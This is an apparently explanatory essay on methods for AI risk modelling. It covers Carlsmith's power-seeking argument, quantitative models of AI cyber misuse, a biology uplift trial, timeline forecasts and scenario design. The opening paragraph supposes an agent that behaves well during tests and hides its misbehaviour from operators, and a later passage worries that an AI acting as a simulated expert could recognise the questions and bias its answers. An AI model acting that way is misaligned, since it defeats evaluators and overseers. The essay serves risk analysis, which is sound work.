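A common mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose testers miss a wrong goal in one agent out of ten, and operators miss misbehaviour in one case out of ten. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that both fail. But an agent that recognised the tests and behaved well during them may be good at hiding from the operators too. If operators miss such an agent's misbehaviour six times out of ten, the chance that both fail is 6%.

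The link can also work in the other direction. Carlsmith expects a serious failure to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. People who have just suffered $1 trillion of damage may therefore be better prepared for the next step than people who have had no warning. An analyst who ignores this will set the probability of the fifth premise too high.

Carlsmith recognises that, when estimating a premise, it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. He also worries that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises lowers the total. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get more than 35% from ten premises, even if the harm is almost certain. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. To check for it, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, gave them 65%,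 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he already knew his first answer, and he concedes that the exercise does little to remove the bias. In an online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that not dividing a claim at all carries the opposite danger, because people may then overlook how many things have to be true.

Leaving out other routes to the same harm makes the estimate too low. If two independent routes each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%. When two routes share a step, such as access to a power grid's controls, the analyst has to estimate the probability of that step once, then multiply it by the chance that the remaining steps of at least one route succeed.

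Carlsmith says his total is a lower bound for this reason. For example, a developer might release an APS system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excludes catastrophes that do not come from AI systems seeking power against people's intentions, so gradual disempowerment by well-behaved systems needs a separate estimate.

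*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for asking how likely a catastrophe is, rather than how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state requires four achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is only 41%. Multiplying the probabilities then makes safety look unlikely, just as it made catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's argument. A commenter in the discussion of the draft made a related point, that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen before 2070, which the commenter thought was far too confident.

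Neither objection shows that 5% is wrong. Humanity could also fail to reach a safe state without suffering a catastrophe by 2070, since it could remain in danger for a long time. But an analyst can estimate the chances of catastrophe and of lasting safety separately, then check whether they are consistent. If these and the chance of continued danger do not add up to 100%, at least one of the estimates has to change.

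### From a threat model to a distribution of harm

Carlsmith's method produces one probability for one very large harm. For smaller harms that may happen many times a year, estimating how much damage AI adds is more useful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure for this.

The first step is to choose scenarios, which here means particular kinds of attack, not whole futures. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in their example, and then select a few that are realistic, that have happened often, or that AI is likely to affect. They include some new kinds of attack but admit that the selection favours familiar ones.

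Next, they divide each scenario into four factors that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The product of these factors is the expected harm in a year. They divide the chance of success further into the steps of the attack, as in a fault tree. Smaller parts are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. However, an expert who estimates a whole attack may allow for routes that nobody wrote down, and a list of steps leaves those routes out. Murray and colleagues set the probability of success by any unlisted route to zero for simplicity.

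The third step is to estimate the harm without AI. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year to extort money from small companies, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $10 million a year. For their own models, the researchers used historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and asked specialists to check the results. They tested one specialist by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was to check, and he objected to all three. This shows that he could spot planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

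Murray and colleagues then look for indicators of what an AI system can do, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score. Suppose they expect 120 groups to make 25 attempts each, with a success rate of 7.5% and the same damage per success. The expected harm is now $22.5 million, more than double the earlier figure, although none of the three factors rises by more than half.

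The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of expert elicitation. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every factor: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They then discuss their reasons in a group, where superforecasters question them, and make a second set of estimates alone. The discussion is meant to share information and correct misunderstandings, so the experts do not have to agree.

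In the last step, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. It first turns each estimate into a curve showing how likely the expert considers each value. In each repetition, it picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the expected annual harm. The results form a distribution. If 90% of them are above $15 million, the analyst can report 90% confidence that the expected annual harm exceeds $15 million.

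This is better than multiplying the best guesses because high values may be much further from the best guess than low ones. For quantities such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the smallest possible value, m the most likely and b the largest. If an expert's curve runs from 10 to 90 attempts a year and the most likely number is 20, the average is 30, so an analyst who used only the best guess would underestimate the number of attempts by a third.

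The distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average harm, but not how much the harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues say they therefore probably underestimate risks in which most of the damage comes from rare, enormous events, and they recommend modelling these risks separately. The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although a crime that becomes easier will probably attract more criminals.

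The researchers think the procedure could also work for biological weapons and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no pre-AI version to serve as a baseline. The researchers don't claim that the procedure works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, so it offers little help with gradual disempowerment.

### The method applied to cyber misuse

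*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimated the harm at three levels of AI ability: none, the best systems available in October 2025, and a future system that can do every task on the benchmarks.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in the elicitation, and nine accepted. The experts estimated only one of the nine models, which concerned ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That model had ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates with reasons. For the remaining models, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert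 checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the models.

Expected harm fell in the other two models, espionage by top-level states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation is that AI tools sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small decreases in several factors multiply into a large one. But the estimation method may also account for part of the fall. The researchers found that the language model often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off high values and lowered the average.

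In the ransomware model, probability estimates from human experts and from experts simulated by a language model differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth. The human estimates also had weaknesses. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently after overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

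Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could say which ones they disagreed with. The comparisons between models are more useful than the dollar amounts, but even the comparisons depend mostly on a language model's estimates for attacks where no human panel gave any.

### From a benchmark score to real-world risk

To connect a benchmark to a risk, the researchers first rank its tasks by difficulty and choose about five, from easy to hard. For each one, they ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably do, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that system would be to succeed at a certain step. An expert might answer 5% for the easiest task, 8% for the middle one and 20% for the hardest. The researchers then draw a line through the answers. When a developer releases a new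 system, the researchers find the hardest task it can reliably do and read the new probability off the line, without consulting the experts again.

The line is a set of opinions, whereas the score is measured. The line also relies on the assumption that a system that can do a hard task can do all the easier ones. For one of the two benchmarks in the cyber study, difficulty was measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve a task, although some tasks take a long time only because they are tedious. For the other, a language model ranked the tasks by difficulty, and an expert checked part of the ranking. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for harder tasks than for easier ones, which should be impossible if doing a harder task implies greater ability overall.

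The main problem is that benchmark tasks differ from real attacks, and even a perfect ranking would not solve it. A benchmark task usually has a fixed answer and no defender who notices the attempt and changes the defences. A real attacker also has to choose a target, ask the AI system the right questions, and recognise when its answer is wrong. Once systems can do every task in a benchmark, a much better system gets the same score as a slightly better one.

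Researchers can avoid part of this chain of guesses by giving people a real task and measuring whether AI helps them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, because language models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with little laboratory experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

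The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four did so in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI got further on average, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

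Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues therefore added an analysis after the trial, pooling the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 times (AI reducing the chance of success) to 2.62 times. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

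An analyst could put the second figure directly into a threat model. If 6% of novices would complete this stage without AI, about 8% would complete it with AI, though the true figure with AI probably lies between 4% and 14%. This would replace one of the experts' guesses with an imprecise measurement. The rest of the threat model would need other evidence, including evidence on how many people would try and what they would have to do afterwards. The result also applies only to beginners, and a trained biologist might use the same AI system much better.

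Part of the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work came from how people used the systems. Participants easily obtained instructions for growing cells, but on another task the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, and people with AI thought less of its help as the weeks passed. A benchmark that tests only a model's knowledge would not reveal any of this.

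The systems in the trial are now more than a year old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them, so the result is only weak evidence that today's systems would have as little effect. A trial takes months to run and analyse, while a benchmark can be run on a new system at once. Trials are therefore most useful for checking how experts translate benchmark scores into estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues propose that researchers publish their predictions before a trial begins. If experts had predicted from the benchmarks that AI would make novices five times as likely to succeed, the laboratory result would have been strong evidence that they overestimated how much risk rises with benchmark scores.

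### What remains unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at which 22 experts discussed what these methods still lack. Murray and others who developed the six-step procedure co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the designers' criticism of their own method.

One unsolved problem is how to represent links between factors. With five factors there are ten pairs that might be linked, and with ten factors there are 45. Most existing models assume that the factors are independent, although an AI system that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others. Estimating the strength of every link may add more uncertainty than the independence assumption caused, so a model with fewer factors is often better.

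Another difficulty is that nobody can model every possible attack, so the experts think many current methods give only lower bounds on the risk. This is a serious problem when a government wants to know whether a system is safe enough to release, because the attacks missing from the model might account for much of the risk. It is less of a problem when the government wants to compare two safeguards.

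The models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Researchers could update the models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, but the participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up. As criminals adopt AI for everyday work, it will also become harder to estimate how much damage they would have done without it, so the third step will gradually lose its baseline.

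Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biology, and the elicitation for a single model can take up to a month of part-time work, so language models are attractive as substitutes for experts. However, the participants were concerned about using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers, and there are hardly any known outcomes to check the answers against.

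This lack of known outcomes is also the hardest problem for the method as a whole. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against trials and testing whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change slightly. The second check can reveal that a model is fragile, but passing it does not show that the model is correct.

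The workshop participants largely agreed that researchers should build several models of the same threat with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If two models give different estimates of the annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, a government has some reason to trust the ranking. It has less reason if both models rely on the same benchmark or the same group of experts.

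### Whether the numbers give false precision

Carlsmith says readers should hold his numbers "very lightly", but he prefers them to a phrase such as "significant risk". Two people can both call a risk significant when one means 1% and the other 30%, and they may never notice that they disagree. If they give a number for each premise, they can find where they disagree. Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some crime tenfold and the damage does not change, the mismatch has to be explained, whereas a prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is compatible with almost any result.

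Murray and colleagues also point to aviation, where the United States requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can test components thousands of times, have decades of records, and know fairly well how a component can fail. No such tests, records or knowledge exist for an AI takeover, and a probability stated in the same form can easily seem more reliable than it is because people associate such numbers with fields that have much better evidence.

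Jackson and colleagues report that several workshop participants similarly worried that, when data are poor, a more detailed model may give "a false sense of accuracy" because its result depends heavily on unchecked assumptions. Carlsmith's 5% estimate can give the same impression even with six premises, because people can easily repeat it without the range of 1% to 40%, or without knowing that he more than doubled it a year later.

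However, those who refuse to give a number still act on an estimate. A company that releases an AI system has judged the risk acceptable, and so has a government that allows the release. If neither says how large it thinks the risk is, nobody can check its reasoning for mistakes. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, provided that they come with their steps, reasons and ranges. One compromise is to report broad bands. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, use a method that places each risk within an order of magnitude. A band loses no information if the analyst can tell 1% from 10% but not 5% from 6%.

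Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the expected damage from some kind of attack is between $10 million and $100 million a year, and a safeguard that costs $500,000 a year would prevent a tenth of it. The safeguard would save between $1 million and $10 million a year, so it is worth buying anywhere in the range. But if a law forbids the release of any AI system that would cause more than $50 million of damage a year, the same estimate does not settle whether a company may release its system. The regulator could be cautious and use the upper end of the range, as Jackson and colleagues suggest may be necessary for thresholds. Even the upper end could be too low if the model leaves out an important route to the harm.

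## How strategic parameters are chosen and turned into scenarios

The decision determines how precise an estimate has to be and which uncertainties are worth including. An uncertain feature of the world is a strategic parameter if changing its value changes which intervention is best. Suppose a government can either train AI inspectors, who need three years before they can start, or give emergency powers to an existing agency, which could act at once but less expertly. The inspectors are the better choice if powerful AI is ten years away, but they will come too late if it is two years away. Timelines are therefore a strategic parameter for this decision.

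A feature can matter a great deal and still fail the test. Suppose the government scores the inspectors at 80 out of 100 in a prosperous economy and 40 in a recession, and the existing agency at 60 and 20. A recession makes both options worse, but the inspectors score higher either way, so the government can leave the economy out of the analysis.

Timelines fail the test for some decisions too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, advise governments to keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timelines. Policies for workers can respond to job losses as they appear. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.)

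The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar test to prepare a set of scenarios for policymakers. Its researchers listed 25 features that could change major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go. They cut the list to nine by keeping features that were as causally independent of each other as possible. For example, they dropped a public backlash against AI because its main effect would be to make an international agreement more likely, and such an agreement was already on the list. They also dropped job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

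This filter keeps an analyst from counting the same uncertainty twice, but it can also remove an important one. CFG dropped a sudden takeoff because it would mostly raise the chance of misalignment. A sudden takeoff would also leave governments less time to react, though, so an analysis that compares inspectors to emergency powers should include it.

### Setting the values

Many parameters are continuous, so an analyst has to divide them into a few ranges before combining them. CFG turned all nine of its parameters into yes-or-no questions. For example, it counted a developer as a "clear front-runner" if it was at least a year ahead of its competitors, and it counted AI research as automated if AI could make the whole process at least three times as fast.

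Such cut-offs are convenient, but they group a lead of eleven months with a lead of two weeks, even though only the longer one would outlast a developer's three-month pause. The analyst should therefore put the cut-off where the best intervention changes, which is at about three months for the pause and three years for the inspectors. A discrete parameter, such as whether a binding treaty exists, needs no cut-off.

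The analyst also has to ask who will use the scenarios. A small country has to prepare for futures with and without a treaty between the United States and China. The American and Chinese governments can decide whether to sign one, so they should treat the treaty as an intervention rather than forecast their own decision.

A forecast of AI progress can allow for deliberate slowdowns or assume there will be none, and forecasters can easily confuse the two. The AI Futures Project, a research group, admitted in 2026 that its documentation had implied its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. It now forecasts how soon AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as is technically feasible. A government can compare these dates with the ones it expects under a slowdown. Someone who has no influence over whether a slowdown happens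 has to estimate how likely it is and adjust the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is if a particular decision is made, because an official cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Conditional forecasts are harder to make. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago found them significantly worse at conditional ones.

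A government deciding whether to tighten its rules needs to know how doing so would change the number of accidents. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell it this. Suppose governments usually tighten their rules after an accident, when further accidents are also likely. Forecasters would then correctly expect more accidents in years when rules become stricter, even though the rules prevent some of them.

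### Timelines at the end of 2026

Published timeline forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, because employers would also have to adopt the machines. Rewording a question can also change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

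Some forecasters expected much earlier dates, and they brought them forward again in November 2026 because of evidence from inside an AI company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause.

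Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

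The table shows how widely forecasts vary. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

| Source of the forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, from Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
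| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026, from Sarma and colleagues | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
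| Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Less than 50% in 2027, but not far below |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, November 2026, from Inc. Russia | AGI | 65% before 2028, up from 50% |

Three months before the April forecast, Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029. A plan based on a single date may therefore need rewriting several times a year.

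There are good reasons not to rely on the METR result alone. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews. In an earlier METR trial that randomized when programmers could use AI tools, they took longer to do their work with the tools than without them. However, those tools were from early 2025, and today's are much more capable.

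Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the forecasts more directly. He argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks than AI 2027 or extrapolations from METR's benchmarks imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than these forecasts predicted.

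Naam and METR could both be right, because benchmark scores may rise faster than usefulness at work. Someone who wants to know when AI will replace researchers should give particular weight to records of real work. But Anthropic has not published comparable records, and Naam uses little of its data, so he can't show that the same gap exists at Anthropic.

An analyst can build scenarios without settling this dispute. For the inspectors, it is enough to include one future in which powerful AI arrives within three years and one in which it arrives later, since both are plausible. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

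### The gap between leading and following developers

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the lead among the top American AI companies at no more than two months. Later that year, the project used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones.

If these figures are right, any leading American company that paused alone for three months might lose its lead, but if all the American companies paused together for that long, they would still be ahead of China. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the actor is a single company or the United States government, which might be able to arrange a joint pause.

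Neither figure is easy to interpret. A reader commenting on the February assessment pointed out that companies lead in different areas, so it may be impossible to say who is ahead overall. Outsiders also usually compare publicly available models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A company may therefore be further ahead than outsiders can tell from its products.

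The gap may also grow if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rival's. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and makes two years of progress in the next year, while its rival makes one year of progress. The leader would then be 19 months ahead, measured at the rival's speed. However, the rival could steal the leader's work instead of repeating it. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. An analyst should therefore estimate the gap both with and without a successful theft.

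### How AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) chooses one value for each of these parameters and tells a story based on them. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, its systems progress from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The story contains many dated figures, so Kokotajlo and colleagues have been able to compare it with what happened.

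| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of software repairs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the leader and other American companies, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between American and Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
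| China begins to merge its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last comparison comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the rest come from the AI Futures Project.

A February 2026 follow-up to AI 2027 estimates the pace of progress from the scenario's numerical predictions. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. The overall estimate was about 0.65. Dividing the time from publication to a predicted event by the pace gives a revised date. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, and its takeoff runs from about 21 to 32 months later. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The follow-up then moves the takeoff to between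 mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for expected slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers.

The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the predictions were first grouped by subject to keep that subject from dominating. Without grouping, the average of the 15 predictions would have been 0.75.

In August 2026 they estimated a pace of 0.7 to 0.9. They had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the increase. They called public awareness of AI their biggest error, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured it poorly.

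By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as AI 2027 had predicted for five months later. In both earlier assessments, AI's contribution to research had been behind the scenario's schedule. That contribution may really have grown within a few months, or the METR report may simply have revealed what was already happening inside Anthropic.

AI 2027 has done better than many other forecasts, but this is only weak evidence that the rest of its story will come true. Its authors chose the measures and did most of the grading, and the part of the story that was easier to predict came first. They wrote that their forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends and were much better grounded than the later ones. They also thought the changes they set in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

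### Scenarios with one or two parameters

To create several scenarios, an analyst can start by varying a single parameter. The economist Anton Korinek, whose work Katzke reviews in his essay for Convergence Analysis, used three values for timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about 5 years.

Anthropic instead varied the difficulty of making AI safe, using optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It could justify the same research in all three, though for different reasons. The research aimed to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of measuring whether they had worked. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques help developers train beneficial systems, and the measurements confirm that these are safe. In the intermediate scenario, the techniques may be what prevents a catastrophe, and the measurements are essential for keeping the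 risk low. In the pessimistic scenario, the techniques fail, and the measurements help Anthropic convince others that the problem cannot be solved.

A scenario with only one parameter leaves out how that parameter interacts with others. For example, the pessimistic case would require a much faster response if AGI were five years away than if it were 20 years away. Planners often take two extreme values for each of two parameters and combine them into a grid of four scenarios. Katzke combines Korinek's three values with Anthropic's three to make a grid of nine.

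The grid shows that the best value of one parameter may depend on the other. Someone considering only timelines would probably prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, because there would be more time to prepare. But if alignment is easy, the same person might prefer the earlier date, because the benefits would come sooner.

### Scenarios with many parameters

Katzke thinks that analysts can usually reason through every combination of up to four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has. He finds that Hua and Belfield reached this limit in a study of whether European Union competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. They used five variables:

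- Which input matters most: algorithms, computing resources or data (3 values).
- How quickly AI develops (3 values).
- What AI systems can do (3 values).
- How many developers have comparable systems (3 values).
- Whether the developers are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate (6 values).

These make 486 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6). Hua and Belfield therefore assessed the law under each variable separately, which left only 18 values to consider. This method could not reveal cases in which the law works under either of two conditions alone but fails when both hold.

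Another way to reduce the work is to rule out combinations that cannot occur. Suppose an analyst has three parameters with three values each:

- Powerful AI arrives within three years, in three to ten years, or later.
- The leading developer is less than three months ahead, three to twelve months ahead, or more than a year ahead.
- There is no international agreement on AI, a voluntary one, or a binding one.

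There are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, scenarios. The analyst decides that governments could not negotiate and enforce a binding agreement within three years, so such an agreement cannot occur together with the earliest arrival of AI. This rules out three scenarios, one for each size of the lead, and leaves 24.

A second rule usually removes fewer new scenarios if it overlaps with the first. For example, an arrival within three years and a lead of more than a year also appear together in three scenarios. If the analyst rules out this pair as well, only two more scenarios are removed, leaving 22, because the first rule already removed the one with a binding agreement.

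CFG began with nine yes-or-no parameters, which gave 512 combinations. Its researchers excluded an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which they considered unrealistic. They did not explore unsolved alignment without automated research, because less capable systems would be less dangerous. They also ruled out combinations with no international agreement, a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, as well as futures in which powerful AI models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale. Applied strictly, these four rules leave 210 combinations. The researchers sorted what remained into about ten groups, then revised the resulting stories with help from outside experts.

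They thought the last kind of future was plausible, but considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. Leaving it out is reasonable for a set of warnings, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the set to decide whether to ban the release of such models, because a ban would do the least good in those futures. One of CFG's finished stories does include harmless open models, though they are mostly older or smaller. When analysts remove a scenario, they should record whether they think it is impossible or only less useful.

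Much larger sets of parameters have too many combinations to rule out by hand. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters with 47 values, which make 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts what they expected for each parameter, then used general morphological analysis, a method for finding which combinations of values fit together. The method is practical because it checks values in pairs, and the 47 values form only about a thousand pairs. The researchers used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios, each representing a cluster of expert forecasts. They named these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence", and described each.

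Clarke and colleagues mapped the connections among 26 parameters that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through each other, and divided each into smaller ones. The map includes threat models, so an analyst can represent an intervention as a change to one parameter and trace its effects on the probability of catastrophe. For example, tighter limits on chip exports might lengthen the American lead. That might give the leader time for more tests, which might make the release of a misaligned system less likely.

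Katzke warns that such a map is fragile because its connections must be right before anyone can use it. With 26 parameters, 325 pairs might affect each other. If the analyst leaves out the possibility that export limits provoke China into a faster race, the map will make the limits look better than they are. Katzke also doubts that a diagram of causes and effects can capture events this complex. The map still helps two people find where they disagree, since one can point to a connection that the other would remove.

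### Scenarios told as stories

Grids and maps usually describe a world at one moment, while a story can show how the parameters change. In AI 2027, China is about six months behind in mid-2026 and then steals one of OpenBrain's best models in February 2027. OpenBrain had improved its security, but not enough to stop a determined government. The story shows policymakers that better security would have to be in place before the model exists.

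AI 2027 follows one main sequence of events, so it can be very detailed. The AI Futures Project has since published a second long scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. CFG's *The future of AI* covers a wider range of possibilities with five stories, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each story has two endings, so there are ten futures.

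In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes one last attempt with a huge training run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better. Many AI companies fail, but cheap, useful AI spreads through everyday life, and people have time to adapt.

In the other ending, the system works, and a competitor lets the public download a similar one with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027, researchers remove the safeguards. Criminals use the system to attack companies and local governments, and the major powers then ban the publication of large models. By then, nobody can remove the dangerous model from the internet. A grid could record that the model is public and the ban is in force, but not that the ban came too late.

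Writing the stories also led CFG to an outcome it had overlooked. Its researchers first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the 20 outside experts they consulted thought the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff. CFG added this as a second ending.

Specific dates make a scenario easier to check, but they can also make it outdated. In Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up at that time. The scenario may still be useful because AI could reach a limit later. An analyst would need to move the dates and find a new reason for the slowdown, since the original one has not stopped progress so far.

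### Linked parameters, mistaken experts and vivid stories

One objection to varying strategic parameters one at a time is that they are too closely linked. A faster takeoff may lengthen the leader's lead, and a longer lead may make an international agreement less attractive to the leader. If analysts treat these parameters as independent, many of their scenarios will be nearly impossible, and the likely ones may get too little attention.

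Ruling out impossible pairs only partly solves this, because most links only make a combination more or less likely. It can also rule out too much. CFG excluded a race between the American and Chinese governments before AI had automated AI research, but governments may start a race because they expect that automation. In AI 2027, China begins to merge its AI companies when AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only about 50% faster, well below CFG's threshold. China has not done this in reality, but the example makes the exclusion doubtful. An analyst can keep doubtful combinations, mark them as unlikely, and remove them only if they would not affect the decision.

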